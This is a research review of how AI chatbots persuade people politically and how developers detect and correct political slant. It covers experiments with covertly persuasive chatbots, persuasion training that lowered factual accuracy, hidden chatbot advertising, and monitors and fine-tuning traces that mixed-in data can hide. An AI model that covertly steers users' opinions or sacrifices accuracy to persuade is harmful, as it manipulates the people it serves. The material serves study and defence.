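Much larger experiments have tested open persuasion. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, their final agreement was 9.4 points higher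 than that of a control group.

The team also tested whether further training would make the models more persuasive. One method was SFT on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would change the user's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two open Llama models, the average effects in percentage points were:

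| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Reward model choosing the replies | +2.32 | −2.22 |

A few thousand examples can change which side a model takes, but in this study several thousand examples of successful persuasion did not make a model noticeably better at arguing. Using a reward model to choose the best of many replies raised the persuasive effect of the small Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so someone with modest resources could build a persuasive chatbot. The method added only 0.63 points on average to commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively.

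Accuracy often fell when persuasiveness rose. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Telling models to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive than any other instruction did, but only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were then accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

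False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The number of claims mattered more, with each additional one adding about 0.3 points. A model that makes more claims apparently also makes more mistakes. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of the model's claims would be inaccurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

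Studies confirm that newer models are good at open persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models moved opinions about five points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, and also got people to give more real money to charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, so the influence isn't limited to survey answers.

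Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. In an American experiment from the 2024 election, about a third remained after a month, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). About one in 25 Americans in that experiment had changed their voting intention straight after the conversation.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The experiments so far told people what to discuss with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose the subject. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then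 had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

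This result is the strongest evidence against the fear that a slanted assistant will change its users' views without their noticing. The experiment was long, and the covert chatbot was designed to change minds, unlike an assistant with an accidental lean. The result for open conversation also shows that people's views on this policy could change.

The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations. The true effect could then be zero or about three times the estimate, though adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that range. Even the larger figure would be far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

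Real-world evidence also suggests that getting people to talk is the difficult part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that people must receive a message before they can accept it. A Democratic consulting firm told CBS News, for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, that it had sent more than 3 million campaign texts in 2026 and that these had led to over 35,000 conversations with voters, or about one for every 86 texts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. This apparent absence is weaker evidence than an experiment, since a shift of a point or two would be hard to detect in ordinary polls.

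### Why the experiments disagree

Fisher and colleagues found clear shifts after about five messages, while Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found almost none after eight weeks. Differences in exposure probably explain most of the gap. Everyone in the first study had to discuss the assigned subject, and in the budget task the chatbot commented directly on the decision. In the second study, people who never mentioned the economic policy never saw the argument about it.

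If the covert argument affected the users who heard it as much as an open conversation would, by 0.36 standard deviations, the average effect of 0.034 would mean that about 9% of users heard it. This is only an illustration, because a remark inside an answer about something else is probably weaker than a full argument. It would usually contain fewer claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims matters a great deal.

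The delay before measurement may explain part of the difference. Fisher and colleagues asked for opinions straight after the conversation, whereas the effect of a covert argument in the second week of an eight-week study had time to fade. But fading can't explain the whole difference. If 40% of the effect of an open conversation remained, it would still be 0.14 standard deviations, about four times the covert effect.

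People may also be easier to persuade on subjects they know little about, such as the Lacey Act, than on an economic policy where they already have a view, but this is unlikely to be the main reason. The budget task involved familiar services like schools and policing, and the open conversation changed many people's views on the economic policy.

The smaller study may also overstate its effects, since its 299 participants were divided among three chatbots and two parties, with only about 50 in each group. They might also have guessed that the researchers expected them to change their answers. Even so, the two studies are compatible, because a hidden slant can affect a decision that someone brings to the assistant and still have little effect on opinions they seldom discuss with it. The eight-week experiment did not test help with budgets or political writing, so it can't rule out effects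 there.

### What one percentage point could do

A one-point shift is small for an individual but could affect many people at once. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots. The covert chatbot argued against each person's view, so the one-point figure applies only to people who initially disagree with the chatbot. Suppose that 100 million people use the same slanted assistant and half of them disagree with it on some policy. If 1% of those 50 million change sides, that is 500,000 people.

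For an election, let $u$ be the share of voters who use chatbots, $m$ the share of those users whose assistant has the slant, $o$ the share of them who start out opposed to its position, $d$ the share of opponents who change their minds, and $c$ the share of those changes that lead to a different vote. A voter who switches between two candidates takes a vote from one and gives it to the other, so the winning margin changes by

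$$\Delta M = 2\,u\,m\,o\,d\,c$$

as a share of all votes. For a state where 5 million people vote, a pessimistic and a more cautious set of assumptions give these results:

| | Pessimistic | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who use chatbots ($u$) | 50% | 50% |
| Users with the slanted assistant ($m$) | 100% | 50% |
| Users who start out opposed ($o$) | 50% | 50% |
| Opponents who change their minds ($d$) | 1% | 1% |
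| Changed minds that change a vote ($c$) | 100% | 10% |
| Votes that switch | 12,500 | 625 |
| Change in margin | 25,000 votes (0.5 points) | 1,250 votes (0.025 points) |

Even the cautious figure exceeds the 537 votes by which George W. Bush won Florida in 2000. But elections that close are rare, and almost any small influence can decide them, such as a local advertisement or the weather.

The values of $m$ and $c$ in the table are assumptions. Most people don't vote on a single policy, so even 10% may be too high for $c$. The calculation also treats the one-point estimate as exact and assumes that every slanted assistant pushes the same way. But GPT and Grok recommended opposite parties to voters in 2026, so some of their effects would cancel out. ChatGPT's memory may also pull different users in different directions. Princeton's follow-up to its election audit, *After the election, ChatGPT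 will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), found that memory moved answers 0.08 standard deviations toward the user's own party, although this could be due to chance. Such a slant would reinforce existing loyalties more than it would change the election result.

An assistant slanted on many policies could have a larger total effect on its users than one slanted on a single policy, but nobody has measured whether the effects would add up.

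### Whether people notice

Many users of a slanted assistant don't notice the slant. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of people who used a biased chatbot said afterwards that it was likely or definitely biased. That is close to chance, and the question itself may have made some people suspicious. Most people in the autocomplete experiments were also unaware of the bias.

Advertising provides a parallel outside politics. *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (The Media Online, 2026) describes an experiment in which two computer scientists gave each of 179 people one of three chatbots for everyday tasks. One was ordinary, one recommended products without disclosing the advertising, and one labelled its advertisements. The hidden advertisements influenced people's choices, and most participants did not realise it.

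Noticing an assistant's slant may not help users much in resisting its influence. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between people who recognised the bias and people who didn't. The comparison is weak because the groups were small and people who notice bias may differ from others in other ways.

Knowledge of AI gave slightly better protection. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people moved less toward the biased models on the conservative subjects, but the budget task showed only weak signs of the same pattern. People rated their own knowledge, and the researchers did not assign it at random, so the result doesn't show that teaching people about AI would protect them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a small amount of such teaching helps.

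People's trust in a chatbot is also a poor guide to whether it has misled them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. Those who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it. Participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, so a model that argued for the theory may have pleased them by taking their suspicion seriously.

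### What disclosure changes

The effect of disclosure depends on what it tells people. Labeling a message as written by AI seems to make no difference to how persuasive it is. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a study in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments for policies such as importing medicines. Support for the policies rose by nearly 10 percentage points whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody, although more than 90% of people believed the label they saw.

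People may be easier to persuade in a conversation when they know they are talking to an AI. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people had said there is little point in arguing with an AI because its position is fixed. The experiments used everyday subjects, such as the best time of day to exercise, and people may argue harder about politics.

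Warning people which side a model favours makes it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation. Some people first read that the model's training data favoured the opposing party, and some of them also saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

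Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The milder partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%. Both warnings reduced persuasion more than a message saying only that AI can be biased and that companies try to correct this. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken view, 34.4% fully reversed it without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning.

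People who saw the stronger warning wrote and argued back more. This fits Tomaino's explanation, because the warning gave them a reason to resist. It may also explain why labels had no effect with written messages, since readers couldn't argue back and the labels contained nothing about political sides.

Warnings don't work in every setting. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the writing assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, and neither message reduced the shift in attitudes. Someone finishing a sentence may have less opportunity to resist than someone in an argument.

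The partisan warnings also lowered people's trust in AI chatbots generally and their willingness to discuss politics with one again. In this experiment, the model presented the consensus among economists, so the warnings made people less receptive to a correction. A politician who calls an assistant biased could have the same effect whether or not the accusation is true.

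## Detecting and correcting a slant

A developer can look for a political slant in the training data, inside the model, and in the finished assistant's answers, while outside auditors usually see only the answers. A slant that one check misses may show up in another, and the earlier a developer finds it, the less work it takes to remove.

### Checking the data before training

An auditor can start by searching a dataset for partisan vocabulary and having a language model label each example left, right or neutral. This would catch most of the openly partisan answers that Chen and colleagues used, but it fails when the slant comes from the choice of questions and no single example is slanted. Suppose a dataset contains 200 questions about regulation, all of them about what a rule costs. The answers can all be accurate and calm, yet the model learns to discuss regulation in terms of cost. To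 detect this kind of slant, an auditor has to look at the whole set and identify what is missing.

A slant in style is harder to find. Labelling each example would have passed almost all of the evolution passages in Donald Trump's style.

An auditor can also ask a language model to read the dataset as a whole. Ye and colleagues told their auditing model to name the features that would matter most in training, such as a consistent voice, recurring names, specialised vocabulary or unstated assumptions about the facts, and then to predict specific changes in behaviour, including on prompts unrelated to the data. Asking how the data will change behaviour is better than asking whether an example is partisan, but even GPT-5.6 Sol often failed to pick a dataset's intended side effect from a list.

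### Persona vectors

A developer can measure how the model represents the text before fine-tuning, rather than reading the text. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that separates answers showing a trait from answers that don't. To make a political version, a developer could average the activations for conservative answers and for liberal answers to the same questions, then subtract one average from the other.

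To forecast the effect of a dataset, the developer compares its answers with the ones that the model would have written itself:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y'_i)\big)\cdot v$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is the dataset's answer, $y'_i$ is the model's own answer, $a$ is the average activation over an answer, and $v$ is the persona vector, scaled to length one. If the dataset's answers average 2.1 along the conservative direction and the model's own average 0.6, the difference is 1.5, so training should push the model to the right. The comparison matters because the same answers could push a left-leaning model to the right and a right-leaning model to the left.

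*From Data to Behavior* forecasts the effect of fine-tuning more directly. It runs the dataset through the model before fine-tuning and condenses the resulting activations into a signature. It then adds the signature to the model's activations while the model answers test questions, to imitate the effect of training. Developers don't have to choose a trait in advance, but they do have to ask the right test questions. The method can also greatly underestimate the effect, as it did for the panda preference.

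The same kind of measurement can continue during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks a model's movement along seven trait directions and uses earlier training runs to learn which movements signal misalignment. When the researchers left three datasets of harmful advice out of those earlier runs, the monitor missed 7.6% of the cases it should have flagged. When they also left out a dataset about extreme sports, it missed 68%. The earlier runs needed to include some clear examples of dangerous training, though not necessarily on the same subject.

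A political monitor would probably have the same weakness. If a developer calibrated it only on openly partisan data, it might not recognise the movement that country-music answers cause. It also might not give an early warning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the misalignment monitor detects significant drift at about the same point in training as tests of the model's answers do.

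These methods take little compute, so researchers can use them to rank many datasets by risk. But they can't show that a dataset is safe, and like the few-shot preview, they don't replace a trial run on a small dataset.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

After training, the developer can put the same political questions to the old and new models, mostly on topics absent from the training data. Asking the new model whether it has changed is not enough, because the weights that may have shifted also produce its description of itself. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to make such self-reports useful by training models to describe how fine-tuning changed them, using 213 fine-tuned models from a public library and 13 safety categories. The reports are meant as a quick first check before full testing, and the developer still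 needs to compare the two models' answers.

Kaplan shows how to make that comparison reliable. First, a null test compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, so a real shift has to be larger. Next, copies of the model are fine-tuned on increasing doses of slanted data to find the smallest dose that the comparison detects. A developer who then finds no shift in a new model can say how large a shift the comparison might have missed.

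Kaplan tried this on two small open models, using medical advice that ranged from entirely correct to entirely harmful. Most of the noise came from variability in the tested model and little from the LLM judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. The harm was concentrated in particular behaviours, and an average score across all behaviours would have hidden it. An average political score can also hide a shift if a model moves right on crime and left on the environment.

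Reasoning before answering made an even bigger difference. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B answered like a model trained on correct advice even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan did not test politics, but operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a developer should test for political shifts in both settings.

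The developer also needs a control model trained on neutral data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences for animals moved irregularly even when the training data carried no preference, and that the strongest initial preferences moved most. If political answers behave similarly, the positions a model already favours are most likely to show a spurious change.

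### Reading the traces of fine-tuning

Sometimes an auditor has a model's weights but not its training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that the weights can reveal what the data were about. They ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

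$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(n) - h_j^{\text{original}}(n)\big)$$

Here $h_j(n)$ is the middle-layer activation at token $j$ of text $n$. The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, so whatever remains after averaging is a constant change in the model's activations on any text.

The team made this difference readable in two ways. They inserted it into a short prompt and recorded which words then became most likely. They also added a magnified version to the tuned model's activations as it generated text, which made the text resemble the training data. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training data that contained only lists of numbers, as in the owl experiment. For this model, "cat" was the fifth most likely token, and "tiger" and "kitty" were also in the top ten, each with a probability below 1%.

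To test the method, the researchers gave the activation results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 tuned models had learned. The agent could also send five prompts to the original and tuned models. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues did not test whether the method detects political lean, and a trace that reveals the subject of the training data may not reveal which political side the data favors. An auditor who saw many words about taxes and investment in the trace would know to test the model's economics answers, but not what slant, if any, the test would find.

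The traces also fade when the training data are varied. Adding one ordinary web document for every ten training examples reduced them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably name the subject. Two of the three models in that experiment retained the false facts they were trained on much better than they retained the traces. Mixing in general data can therefore hide a slant from this method without fully removing it. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left almost no readable trace. The method suits an auditor who suspects that a business tuned an open model on one narrow dataset, but it is of little use for detecting the default lean of a commercial assistant.

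### Paired prompts

A fully trained assistant may be slanted even if it never states an opinion. For example, it may write a persuasive essay for one party and a hesitant one for the other. Evaluators can test for this with paired prompts, which make the same request from opposing political sides, such as an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and one in favour of the Republicans'. They compare the quality of the help, so they don't have to decide which policy is right.

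Anthropic published a large automated version in November 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that the Trump administration was then intensifying its campaign against "woke AI", which gave the company a commercial reason to show that Claude was neutral. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks including essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence on both sides. It separately recorded whether an answer acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

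Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions, so others could repeat the test. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, ran it on newer models. The even-handedness scores were:

| Developer | Anthropic's results, 2025 | Phan and colleagues' results, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% |
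| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95% | Claude Opus 4.7: 90% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 66% | none |

Grok's score could have fallen because of the newer model, a different setup or a different grader. Anthropic had tested Grok 4 with its system prompt and with reasoning on. The low score is surprising because Grok 4.3 gave almost as many right-leaning as left-leaning answers in the Washington Post's test. A model can evidently express balanced opinions on average and still help unequally with matched requests.

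In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded answers from Claude and other models for even-handedness, and Anthropic checked its verdicts against GPT-5's. The two graders agreed on 92% of the pairs of answers in a sample, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but avoided the request. The comparison between companies' models is less reliable because Claude had a system prompt asking for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

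Anthropic used the test again in its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 and found the model more even-handed than Claude Opus 4.8, mainly on requests to argue for a position. Opus 4.8 more often wrote a fuller essay for one side or attached disclaimers to only one side. The improvement was largest without the system prompt, which suggests that the change is in the weights. On the company's consumer site, the share of answers that acknowledged opposing views rose from 59.5% to 75.8%, and refusals fell.

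### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For example, a user might ask neutrally what purposes the border serves, or claim that the country is being invaded. A good answer should keep the same facts and coverage whichever way the user asks.

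GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1 (worst) for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Scores were near their best on neutral and mildly slanted questions. Charged liberal questions produced more of these faults than charged conservative ones did.

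These figures are hard to interpret on their own. The rubric is so strict that even OpenAI's reference answers don't score zero, and a score of 0.1 has no obvious meaning for a user. The 30% improvement is more informative, because any constant error by the grader affects old and new models alike. But OpenAI wrote the standard, the prompts and the reference answers, and used its own model as the grader. The test also excludes web search, which can change an assistant's answers considerably, as the voting recommendations from Grok showed.

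Each company tests only for the faults it defines. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only when the user hasn't asked for one side, so its score is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT writes equally good essays for both parties. Anthropic does test whether a model helps both sides equally, but a model could pass and still lean left when someone asks an open question. A bad result on either test is good evidence of a problem, but a model that does well may still have a kind of slant the test doesn't measure.

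### Training a model to be consistent

A developer who traces a slant to one dataset can rebalance it, mix in general examples, freeze the neurons that political topics share, or restart from the original model. None of these removes a slant that the original model had. Phan and colleagues instead train the model directly on how it treats the two sides.

One paper addresses covert political bias, which it defines as unequal treatment of comparable subjects from opposing sides, through emphasis, wording or effort, without any stated opinion. It lists 38 techniques, including leaving out context, choosing loaded words, and demanding more proof from one side. In one example, GPT-5.5 responded to a request for a harsh critique of Christianity with a long catalogue of harms. When asked for the same critique of Islam, it refused to attack the religion as a whole and instead criticised particular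 governments and movements. Either answer might be defensible alone, so a user who sees only one can't detect the unequal treatment.

To measure this, they paired 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, and asked models to describe each as good or bad in various ways. One score, sentiment consistency, compares the framing of the two answers. The other, helpfulness consistency, measures how fully the model does what the user asked. A model needs to score well on both, because it could frame the two answers equally by hedging every answer, or be very helpful by adopting the question's slant.

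The training method is reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. Half ask how good or bad a position is, and the reward is higher for a direct, substantial answer. The other half simply ask about a topic. For each of those topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one subtly left-leaning and one subtly right-leaning answer in advance. A judge places the model's answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5, and the reward is

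$$r = r_{\text{bias}} \times r_{\text{help}}$$

The reward multiplies $r_{\text{bias}}$ by $r_{\text{help}}$, so the model can't make up for an empty answer by being neutral. For $r_{\text{bias}}$, an answer at the midpoint scores 4, one with a slight lean scores 2, and one with a strong lean scores 1. For $r_{\text{help}}$, a substantial answer scores 3, an evasive one scores 1, and a broken one scores 0. A balanced, substantial answer therefore gets 12, a substantial answer with a slight lean gets 6, and a balanced but evasive answer gets 4.

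Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B in this way and had GPT-5.5 score the results:

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

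After training, a small open model scored higher on the main test than every commercial model tested. It also had the best average under three other judges, and its score on Anthropic's paired prompts, which use different wording, rose from 82% to 98%. The gain on Anthropic's prompts is important because the training and the main test share the same list of techniques, so some improvement on the main test was expected.

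Training showed no loss of helpfulness on political requests, but the system prompt reduced it. Anthropic's instructions made Claude's framing more equal but its answers less complete, by nearly the same amount. These scores don't measure unrelated abilities such as mathematics, which a developer would have to check separately.

The name "helpfulness consistency" is also misleading, since the score averages how helpful the answers are and doesn't compare the two sides. A model that gave both sides equally mediocre help would score 50%. A score of 95.1% leaves little room for inequality, because even if one side received perfect help, the other would be at about 90%. It is harder to say whether so much help is desirable, since the subjects include extremists such as Nick Fuentes and the score rises when a model praises them without reservation.

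Training for equal treatment moved the model's own preferences only part of the way to the centre. Its choices between policies went from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. The training was not aimed at these preferences, and the result shows that a model can treat both sides more equally while still favouring one.

The method also depends on how Gemini portrays left and right. If its right-leaning samples were milder than its left-leaning ones, the midpoint would be left of centre, and training would build that error into the model. GPT-5.5 would have been a poor choice for writing the samples, because fewer than half of its pairs differed enough to be usable. Some of the 50 pairs are also questionable, since it isn't obvious that an even-handed writer should treat empathy and logic alike, or Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter.

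### What neutrality should mean

Correcting a slant requires a target, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. The unbiased answer to a question such as whether the government should raise the minimum wage depends on which definition is used.

An assistant that aims for balance would present the case for and against with equal care. The main danger is false balance, where a fringe claim gains credibility because it appears beside a well-supported one as its equal. Phan and colleagues include this in their list of manipulative techniques. Anthropic addresses it by asking for several perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This is sensible, but partisans also disagree about where consensus exists. The middle position on an issue also may not be the one most people would accept. Phan and colleagues suggest that developers could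 aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates before it recommends a policy. Other researchers have simulated one with language models, though the simulated citizens might share the models' lean.

Putting accuracy first avoids false balance. The assistant would report what studies have found about wages and jobs, whichever party that helps. But no study can settle how many lost jobs a higher wage is worth, and a selection of true facts can mislead. Conservatives may also distrust whoever decides what is accurate, especially since reward models trained only on truthfulness acquired a left lean. Supporters can reply that accuracy is a minimum requirement that rules out false answers and leaves the choice among true ones to some other principle.

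Refusing to take sides looks like the safest policy for a company, but it makes more sense if the assistant withholds only its own opinion and still explains the arguments, which is roughly how Anthropic trains Claude. An assistant that refuses to discuss the minimum wage at all is useless to a student writing about it, and OpenAI counts unjustified refusals as a form of bias. Withholding opinions also doesn't address a slant in tasks where nobody asks for an opinion, such as comments on a city budget.

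The remaining option is to offer assistants with openly labelled viewpoints instead of one neutral assistant, much as newspapers do. Anthropic already allows businesses that use its API to configure Claude to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes a more limited choice, in which users adjust tone and style while the facts stay the same. Critics can object that people would pick assistants that confirm what they already believe. But labels also make a slant easier to resist, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found when they warned people which party a model favoured. Labels are useful only if they are accurate, and Gab's conservative assistant Arya often gave only left-leaning arguments.

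These principles conflict less than the debate suggests. An assistant can be accurate about facts, balanced about values and reticent about its own opinions, and a company can label a product that departs from this. People still disagree about which questions are matters of fact, and training cannot resolve that disagreement. A developer can at least publish the questions it treats as settled, so that people can challenge the list.

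### What outsiders could check

Most evidence about commercial assistants comes from their developers or from outsiders who can only question the models. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not disclose the training data or methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. American procurement rules let agencies ask for system prompts and bias tests but don't require vendors to publish them.

If developers published their data sources, researchers could count left- and right-leaning material, as Ceron and colleagues did for open models. If developers also published the fine-tuning data, researchers could train a small open model on each dataset, with a neutral control, to see which datasets cause a shift. A list of sources alone would allow only the count, and researchers could learn little from it about the text that models wrote for training.

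Permanent version names would make it possible to compare a model before and after an update. Kaplan points out that providers update models under unchanged names, and cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An outsider who finds a political shift in such a model can't tell when it happened or what else changed. Developers would also have to keep old versions, and the system prompts they ran under, available for long enough to test.

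Published test results are most useful when they include every prompt and answer, the grader's instructions and the reasoning setting. Anyone could then rescore the answers with another company's model or with people from both parties. For Grok, rescoring would show whether the fall from 96% to 53% came from its answers or from the grading.

Outsiders would still need an auditor with access to the company's systems to confirm that a published dataset is complete, or that the company tested the same model its customers use. They would also miss whatever an assistant's memory adds for each user, unless they tested through volunteers' accounts, as the Princeton team did.
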